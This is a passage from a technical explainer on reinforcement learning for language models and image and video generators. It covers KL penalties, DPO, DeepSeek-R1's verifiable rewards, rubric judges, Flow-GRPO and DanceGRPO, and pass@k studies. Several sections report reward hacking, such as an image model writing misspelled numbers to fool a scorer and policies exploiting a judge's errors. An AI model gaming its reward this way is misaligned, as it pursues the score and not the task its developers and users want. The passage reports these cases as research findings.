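$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for r in the average penalized reward cancels the reference model and leaves

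$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

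Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy's odds of answering correctly are exp(1/β) times the reference model's odds.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a correct answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The change is so abrupt because raising the probability from 1% to 100% gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. The resulting penalty is 2.3 at β = 0.5, which is more than the reward could offset, but only 0.46 at β = 0.1.

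Two responses with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Without a penalty, nothing restores that ratio once early random draws have shifted it. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, but a softmax never assigns exactly zero, and the formula doesn't settle whether training adds new abilities in practice. Nor does it predict how long training takes. Computing the normalizing constant Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, so policy-gradient training has to approach the optimum through samples. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight sampled responses contain no correct answer to learn from.

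The same β can also have different effects in different software. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. For each response it uses the estimate u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This estimate is never negative, and its average over the policy's responses is the intended KL divergence. However, its gradient on a sampled response is $(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages over fresh samples to the gradient of the reversed divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The reversed divergence strongly penalizes a policy that stops producing responses the reference model often writes. In the example above, the probability of the correct answer would settle at about 51% for β = 0.5 and 90% for β = 0.1, instead of 7%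 and 99.6%.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the optimum can also be read backwards. Any policy is the optimum for some reward, namely

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the incomputable Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss for the policy itself:

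$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

where h(y) is a response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss on a fixed set of comparisons by ordinary gradient descent. It needs no separate reward model or critic, and the model generates no text during training. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices correctly and there are enough comparisons, DPO's target is the same π* that the preference pipeline approaches with PPO.

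At the start, the policy equals the reference model and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training with β = 0.1 doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The expression in brackets is then 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls only to 0.626. For a pair that people would split 90 to 10, the optimum multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 3.5 billion. Spread over a few hundred tokens, this is a modest change in each token's probability.

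The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, like a policy-gradient update with one positive and one negative advantage. Pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly get the most weight, and a pair's weight shrinks as its ranking improves. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarization, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These tests are old and small by current standards, and none of them involved long reasoning.

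The DPO loss can improve even as the preferred response becomes less likely. For example, halving the probability of the preferred response and cutting the other to an eighth gives the same loss of 0.626 as before. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. PPO would sample such responses sooner or later, and the reward model would score them. DPO saves computation by not sampling, but this also means that such responses are never scored.

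### Rewards from checked answers

A verifiable reward comes from a check such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program's tests. DeepSeek used only rewards of this kind to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting directly from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo, Yang and colleagues described the work in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in September 2025.

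The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For mathematics problems, a rule compared the model's final answer with the known answer, and the model had to give that answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. For programming problems, software ran the code on test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for these tasks because it had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

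Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million graded responses. Automatic checks make training on this scale practical, since grading the responses by hand at one minute each would take about 44 years of full-time work.

On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematics students, the average accuracy of single answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Choosing the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average human competitor's score. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although earlier work by Liu and colleagues suggests that GRPO's loss can cause some such growth on its own. At step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped because DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Presumably some responses had been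 running out of space before they reached an answer.

Two of the settings let the policy move far from where it started. The KL coefficient β was 0.001, so with the usual form of the penalty, going from a 1% chance of a correct answer to near certainty would reduce the reward by only about 0.005 points. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move away again from a new starting point. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, optimizing fully five times in a row, with a new reference model each time, would reach the same 99.6% as optimizing once with β = 0.1.

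DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. The figure for the third stage comes from a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

| Stage | Training | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable, conversational solutions | None |
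| 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | Accuracy, format and language consistency |
| 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, including the best responses from stage 2 | None |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts | The same rules for reasoning, plus reward models for general requests |

The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. It slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the results easier to read. In the last stage, preference rewards applied only to the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. DeepSeek says it left reward models out of reasoning tasks because rules are harder to exploit and need less computation. The survey suggests a different explanation, which may also be true, that preference rewards became workable only once the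 earlier stages had established the reasoning.

In DeepSeek-R1's second stage, DeepSeek set GRPO's clip range ε to 10, whereas 0.2 is typical for PPO. The limits on the ratio are then −9 and 11. Because a ratio can't be negative, the lower limit has no effect, and clipping can no longer remove the gradient for a response with a negative advantage. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, lower values of ε cut off the gradient for too many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values risk instability. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the lower limit can do damage.

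### Rubrics and model judges

A language model can judge qualities that no rule can check, such as whether an essay is persuasive or medical advice is clear. It can compare two responses or give each one a score.

DeepSeek-R1's reward model for helpfulness learned from comparisons of this kind. DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair of responses four times. DeepSeek randomized which response came first, because model judges tend to favor one position, and kept only pairs with a clear average preference. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset, so that the reward model would not simply learn to give longer text higher scores. This left 66,000 pairs. A separate safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness score covered only the final summary shown to the user, while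 the safety score covered the reasoning too.

A rubric makes the judge's task more specific. The developer lists criteria, often separately for each prompt, instead of asking how good a response is overall. For a question about a medicine's side effects, the criteria might be that the response names the common side effects (4 points), says when to see a doctor (3 points), uses plain language (2 points) and mentions interactions with alcohol (1 point). A response that meets the first and third criteria gets 6 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.6. The training loop treats this like any other reward. Rafailov and colleagues describe an earlier use of written instructions for model judges, in which a language model compared responses for safety and people supplied only the text of the rubric.

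Rubrics extend checking to tasks with no single right answer, and anyone can read their criteria. But a rubric gives no credit for qualities its author forgot. The judge also makes mistakes, and training on its verdicts rewards the policy for exploiting them.

Noisy scores cause a further problem with GRPO. Suppose eight responses to a prompt are equally good, and the judge's scores differ only by random errors of about 0.02. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, also about 0.02, so the advantages are as large as in a group with real differences in quality. A pass-or-fail check would have given all eight the same reward, producing no update. Averaging several verdicts shrinks the errors, but the division scales them back up. The case for leaving out the division, or for skipping groups whose scores are nearly equal, is therefore stronger with a model judge.

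### Sessions with tools

In agent training, a trajectory is a whole session in which the model writes commands, and software runs them and adds the results to the text the model reads next. A model fixing a bug might open a file, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The reward might be 1 if all the tests pass at the end.

*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as a black-box function from the model's request to an observation. The policy gradient can be estimated without knowing how the tool works, because the environment drops out of it. If a session contains 2,000 tokens from the model and 18,000 from files and error messages, only the model's 2,000 belong in the sum of log-probabilities. Software has to mask out the rest, or training would reward the model for predicting the contents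 of files that happened to appear in successful sessions.

The model usually sees only part of the situation, such as one file from a large program, so it also has to learn what to look at. Cui and colleagues give the example of ReTool, which lets a model run code while it reasons and uses the final result to teach it when to run code. Other projects train models to manage their own memory, because a session that keeps every turn grows without limit. If the model replaces old turns with a summary, the session is no longer one continuous text, so the software has to calculate the probability of each turn from the shortened text that the model actually read.

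Long sessions make credit assignment harder because the feedback comes late and, as Shen and colleagues point out, has to be traced back over many decisions. They also make success rarer. If a task takes 20 decisions, each correct 95% of the time, and any mistake causes failure, the model succeeds 36% of the time. With 100 decisions it succeeds 0.6% of the time, and 95% of groups of eight sessions contain no success. These figures are pessimistic because real agents can often notice and correct a mistake, but they suggest why a developer might start with shorter tasks or give partial credit for intermediate results.

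Sessions in a group can be compared fairly only if each one also starts with its own fresh copy of the files, database or website. Otherwise, one attempt can change the conditions for the next. If a server fails during a session, that session may get a reward of 0, and the update will discourage everything the model did in it, including good decisions.

### How results change with more compute

Most comparisons of training methods use short runs, and the winner of a short run need not win a long one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted the success rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

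$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute spent, $R_0$ the success rate before training, and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Two invented methods, both starting at 0.20 with B = 1, illustrate why short runs can mislead. One has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches half of its possible gain after one unit of compute, while the other has a ceiling of 0.70 but needs four units.

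| Compute | Ceiling 0.60, halfway at 1 | Ceiling 0.70, halfway at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Khatri and colleagues found that training recipes differ in their ceilings. But many details that researchers argue about, including how to average the loss and how to normalize advantages, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling and hardly moved the ceiling. If this holds more widely, the dispute over GRPO's standard deviation is largely about efficiency. The team combined the best-performing choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the early part of the run predicted the later results well.

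Such a curve applies only to one model, one set of problems and one kind of reward. Even if it shows a ceiling on held-out problems similar to the training problems, the model might learn more from other data.

### What developers publish

DeepSeek released its models and published its reward rules, learning rate, batch size, KL coefficient, clip range and the number of steps in each main stage, so anyone with enough hardware can test its claims about the method. OpenAI was similarly open about InstructGPT in 2022, publishing the size of each dataset, the loss functions and how often its contractors agreed with each other.

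OpenAI gave few details about training when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It reported that the model learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning and that results kept improving with more training compute, but its chart of this improvement had no numbers on the compute axis. For o1 and other models released without full training details, outsiders generally can't tell how much of the reward comes from checks, rubrics or human preferences, or how strongly a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

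## How does the method work for image and video generators?

Policy-gradient training uses the probability that the model gave to its own output. A language model can compute this in one forward pass, but most image generators can't. They build a picture through many small random steps, and the probability of the whole picture is hard to compute. The probability of each step is easy to compute, though, and training needs only these step probabilities.

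### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, software mixes varying amounts of random noise into pictures, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. At each step, the network takes the current noisy picture and the text prompt and estimates the noise. The software then removes a little of that noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. This often repeats for dozens of steps.

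Let $x_T$ be the starting noise, $x_0$ the finished image and c the prompt. Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

The network supplies the mean $\mu_\theta$. The noise level $\sigma_t$ is fixed in advance, and the I means that every number in the image gets independent noise of the same size. The log-probability of a step is then just a squared distance:

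$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

The probability of the finished image is much harder to compute. The same picture can come out of infinitely many paths through the noise, and its probability adds up all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

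This integral runs over every possible value of every number in every intermediate image, and it has no known formula.

### Denoising as a trajectory

Two teams working independently avoided the integral by treating the whole path as the trajectory: Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next image. Every step earns a reward of 0 except the last, which earns the score r of the finished picture. The average reward over pictures equals the average reward over paths, so the log-derivative identity can be applied to the path:

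$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

The method is REINFORCE with denoising steps in place of tokens. For a single number in the image, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the predicted mean is $(x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$. Suppose the network predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ of 0.50, the noise level $\sigma_t$ is 0.10, and the random draw $x_{t-1}$ is 0.58. The slope is then 0.08/0.01 = 8. The update moves the predicted mean up, towards the drawn value, if the finished picture scores better than average, and down if it scores worse.

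Black and colleagues named their algorithm denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). One version takes a single REINFORCE step per batch of 256 images. The other takes four steps per batch, using importance ratios and PPO's clip, and performs slightly better. It needed a clip range of 0.0001, far narrower than those used to train language models.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" used a policy-gradient method called DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4, an early open image generator, with 50 denoising steps per picture. One task rewarded small file sizes after JPEG compression and another rewarded large ones. Prompts can't control file size because captions rarely mention it. A third task used a predictor of aesthetic quality trained on 176,000 human ratings. In the last task, a vision-language model described the picture, and the reward measured how closely the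 description matched the prompt. DDPO beat reward-weighted regression, which repeats ordinary denoising training on the model's own images and gives high-scoring ones more weight. Reward-weighted regression treats the finished image as a single action, so it has to approximate the image's log-probability.

Before reinforcement learning, the model never managed to draw some of the prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike, but it improved on them because it was also training on other animals and activities. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues suggest this happened because animals doing human activities are mostly cartoons in the pretraining data, or because the vision-language model recognizes simple drawings more easily.

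DPOK adds a KL penalty. The divergence between two models' finished images is as hard to compute as the images' probabilities, so Fan and colleagues penalize an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at each step. When both models use the same noise level, each step's divergence is the squared distance between the two predicted means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$.

The reward was the score from ImageReward, a network trained on human judgements of pictures. Training Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 183 varied prompts raised its average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58, while a separate aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35. In another test, the original model responded to the prompt "Four roses" with pictures of whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Training on that prompt alone made the model draw flowers.

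### Why flow models need a different sampler

Many newer image and video generators use flow matching. During training, the software draws a straight line from a picture $x_0$ to pure noise $x_1$, so that a point on the line is $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, with t now running from 0 to 1. The network $v_\theta$ learns the average direction of travel, $x_1 - x_0$, of the lines through each point. Generation starts at the noise and follows this direction backwards in steps of size h:

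$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\, v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Once the starting noise is drawn, this formula determines every later point, so $\sigma_t$ is 0 and calculating the slope $(x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$ would require dividing by zero. The finished image still has a probability density, but finding it takes a lot of computation. The model also explores little, because it can vary its attempts only through the starting noise.

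The solution in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, is to add randomness and compensate for it. (This is a different team from the one behind Dr. GRPO.) In mathematical terms, they replace an ordinary differential equation with a stochastic one. Each step becomes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big(v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\, \hat n\Big) + \sigma_t \sqrt{h}\; \varepsilon, \qquad \hat n = x_t + (1-t)\, v_\theta$$

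where ε is standard normal noise. The quantity $\hat n$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image, because substituting $x_1 - x_0$ for $v_\theta$ gives exactly $x_1$. Each step therefore removes some additional old noise and replaces it with fresh noise.

Halfway through, at t = 0.5, with h = 0.1 and $\sigma_t$ = 0.7, a step adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 and removes an extra 4.9% of the estimated noise. If the estimate is exact, the noise left in the image has a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.40 on the deterministic path. This difference disappears as the steps become infinitely small. In that limit, the random sampler produces the same distribution of images as the deterministic one at every noise level, although individual paths differ. With 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could not see a difference between the two samplers' finished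 images.

Each step is now a Gaussian with a known mean and standard deviation, so the DDPO update works again. However, the equivalence between the random and deterministic samplers assumes that the network has learned the correct average direction for its training data. Reward training changes the network, so the two samplers may no longer agree afterwards. Liu and colleagues still found that the gains from training with the random sampler carried over to pictures from the deterministic one.

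### What Flow-GRPO gained

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, using groups of 24 images per prompt. One reward came from GenEval, a benchmark with prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector checks the number, color and position of the objects. For that prompt, a picture with three giraffes gets a counting reward of 0.75. In a separate run, the reward was the share of characters that the model rendered correctly on a sign.

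| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Text on signs | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Counting 5 or 6 objects, after training on 2 to 4 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Flat spatial relations in T2I-CompBench++ | 0.29 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o, the strongest other model in the comparison, scored 0.84 on GenEval. The comparison favors Flow-GRPO because its training prompts came from the benchmark's templates, with the test prompts removed, and the same kind of detector supplied both the reward and the test score. The last two rows are better evidence of a general skill. Scores rose in six of seven categories on T2I-CompBench++, which has substantially different objects and relationships.

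Training ran on 24 Nvidia A800 GPUs. Generating images takes much of the time, so Liu and colleagues used only 10 denoising steps during training and went back to 40 for testing. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images have visible flaws, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better than others. Adding too little noise slowed learning, and adding too much ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

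### Video and later work

In *DanceGRPO*, published the same month, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a similar conversion and applied it to video as well as images. They trained HunyuanVideo, an open text-to-video model, on 64 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The reward came from VideoAlign, a learned scorer that rates visual quality and motion quality. VideoAlign also scores how well a video matches its text, but that score was too unstable to use. Visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85, reported gains of 56% and 181%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a learned score can be arbitrary, and because the model was trained to raise the same scores. However, human artists also preferred the trained model's videos in a test with 200 prompts.

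All samples in a DanceGRPO group start from the same noise. Xue and colleagues found that using different starting noise within a group led to unstable training and reward hacking in video, probably because the policy doesn't choose the starting noise, so reward differences caused by it don't reflect the quality of the policy's own steps. When the samples share a start, the group's average reward is a baseline for that starting noise.

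Both algorithms give every denoising step in a path the same advantage. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points this out and proposes optimizing chunks of steps instead of single steps. The steps are not equally important. When Xue and colleagues trained only on the first 30% of steps, those closest to pure noise, the model achieved much, but not all, of the improvement it got from training on every step. They settled on skipping a random 40% of steps to save computation.

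According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), researchers have since extended Flow-GRPO to 3D objects, speech enhancement and models that control robots. *MT-EditFlow* (2026) uses rewards to train a model that edits an image over several rounds of instructions. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reduces the computation needed for sampling by reusing images from older versions of the model, and uses importance ratios to correct for the difference between the older and current versions.

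Other methods don't need the path probabilities. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FPO, which replaces PPO's importance ratio with an approximate one computed from the flow-matching loss, so it needs no exact probability density. If the current model has a lower loss on a sampled output than the old model had, FPO treats that output as having become more probable.

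### Sending gradients back through the sampler

An image is a list of continuous numbers, so the pathwise derivative can be used as well as the policy gradient. If the scorer is a neural network, backpropagation can run from the score through the finished image and all the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. For a 512 × 512 color image, one backward pass gives the slope of the reward with respect to each of its 786,432 numbers, whereas a policy gradient uses only the reward itself, which is a single number.

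This approach requires a differentiable scorer, so it can't use file sizes, object counts or character errors without a smooth substitute. Backpropagation through the full chain also needs the intermediate results of every step, so 50 steps take about 50 times the memory of one unless the software recomputes those results or stops the backpropagation early. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients for Stable Diffusion because backpropagation uses so much memory and gradients through so many steps can become numerically unstable. A policy gradient treats the sampled images as fixed data, so the software can process one step at a time and add up the gradients.

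Xue and colleagues compared DanceGRPO with ReFL, a method that uses reward gradients, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. HPS predicts human preferences, and CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The HPS and CLIP columns come from separate runs, each trained only on the score in its column.

| Method | HPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
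| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

ReFL came within 0.01 of DanceGRPO on both scores, so these results give little reason to avoid reward gradients when the scorer is differentiable and there is enough memory. Xue and colleagues wrote in 2025 that production models mostly relied on ReFL and DPO because earlier policy-gradient methods were unstable on large sets of prompts. They put the limit at around 100 prompts, which seems too low, since Black and colleagues had trained on 398.

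### Pictures that exploit the scorer

Image scorers measure only part of what people want from a picture, and training can raise the score while the rest gets worse. When Black and colleagues rewarded a model for large file sizes for long enough, it stopped drawing animals and produced noise. When they rewarded it for showing a given number of animals, it learned to write the number instead. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, which misled the vision-language model scoring it.

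In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward with and without a KL penalty, then used other scorers to rate pictures generated from a separate set of prompts. One of these scorers, DeQA, rates visual defects such as distortion and damaged texture.

| Model | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
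| Trained with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |

The GenEval score doesn't reflect the difference in image quality between the two trained models, because an object detector can find four giraffes even in an ugly picture. The KL penalty preserved almost all of the image quality at the same GenEval score, but training took longer. Black and colleagues had cited earlier work suggesting that a KL penalty may do no more than stopping training early. These results contradict that, at least for this task, because stopping the unpenalized run early would have meant a lower GenEval score. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

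Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their experiments. Their rewards were mostly scores for general appeal, which fall when a picture looks bad. Liu and colleagues also found that image quality held up without the penalty when they trained on PickScore, a reward of this type. But the pictures became less varied, which scoring them one at a time can't detect. They converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results.

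Another remedy is to combine scorers. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX, an open image generator, on HPS alone, its pictures looked unnatural and oily, and its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. With CLIP added as a second reward, the GenEval score was 0.687. The HPS score was 0.343, lower than the 0.372 reached with HPS alone but above the original 0.304.

### Language models that use diffusion

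Some language models also generate by diffusion. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at each step, in any order rather than left to right. The probability of the finished text is again hard to compute, because it is a sum over all the orders in which the blanks could have been filled. A response of 20 tokens, filled in one at a time, has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. But the probability of each step is easy to compute, since the network gives a probability for every token it fills in. If the rule for choosing the positions doesn't depend on the parameters, the sum of these log-probabilities can be used directly in the policy gradient, with one reward for the finished text.

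*LaDi-RL* (2026) applies diffusion to a model's reasoning in a latent space, which uses continuous numbers instead of tokens. The diffusion steps can therefore be Gaussian, as in an image generator, and the paper builds on Flow-GRPO's random sampler. It reports that this approach prevents entropy collapse, in which a policy's responses lose their variety during training.

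## Does the training add abilities or make existing ones more likely?

A policy-gradient update acts only on responses the model has sampled, so if the model never writes a correct solution to a problem, no update directly reinforces one.

But the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem also changes its answers to others. Suppose a hard problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time, so it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the model solves the hard problem about 3% of the time, even though no solution to it has earned a reward.

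Whether the training adds a new ability or makes an existing one more likely depends partly on how "ability" is defined. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether the model before reinforcement learning finds the same solutions when given many more attempts.

### How much information does a reward carry?

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues, puts a limit on what a model can learn from its rewards. For a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, the average information in one result is

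$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries 1 bit of information per attempt at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. A model that always fails gets no information from the reward.

The update from one response is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by its advantage. That gradient depends on the model and its random draws, but not on which answers the grader accepts. All the update's information about the grader therefore comes from the advantage, which can't carry more information than its own entropy. The 5.3 million graded responses behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero carried at most one bit each about correctness, or 0.66 megabytes in total. Supervised training has a target for every token, so a 1,000-token example can carry about 1,000 bits at a typical loss of about 1 bit per token.

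Rewards often provide less information than the bound allows, because many results only confirm earlier ones. More importantly, the bound limits information about the reward, not how much behavior can improve. One bit can be enough to choose between two methods that a model already has, and that choice can change thousands of tokens. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the answer to a mathematics problem already follows from the question. Training therefore only has to make the model better at computing the answer. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became superhuman at Go by learning from the results of its own games. So the small amount of information in rewards can't settle whether training adds abilities.

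### Base models that catch up

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected score on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A success rate of 1% gives a pass@256 of 92%. To reduce noise, researchers draw n samples, of which c are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one success:

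$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained with rewards from checked answers. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led at k = 1, but their base models overtook them at values of k in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led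 by about nine points at k = 128.

In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
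| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore came when the model was still improving on its training problems but gaining little on the test problems. The choice of algorithm made little difference, since models trained with PPO, RLOO, DAPO and two other algorithms all finished within about two points of the base model's pass@256.

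When k is large, a model can get the right answer by lucky guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. One reply to Yue and colleagues is therefore that a fair test has to score the reasoning as well as the answer. They checked some of the reasoning by hand. On grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain most of the base models' success.

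By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by distillation on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions clearly and consistently beat its base model across the range of k. A teacher supplies solutions that the student would rarely sample, which a reward can't do.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers similar evidence from easier problems. It looks at 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right after training but had got wrong before, when it always picked its most probable token. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and nearly a quarter of its individual attempts were correct. *What Broke & Why* overstates its own test on Qwen3-14B by calling it decisive. Pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which matches 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

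### Solutions that the starting model rarely finds

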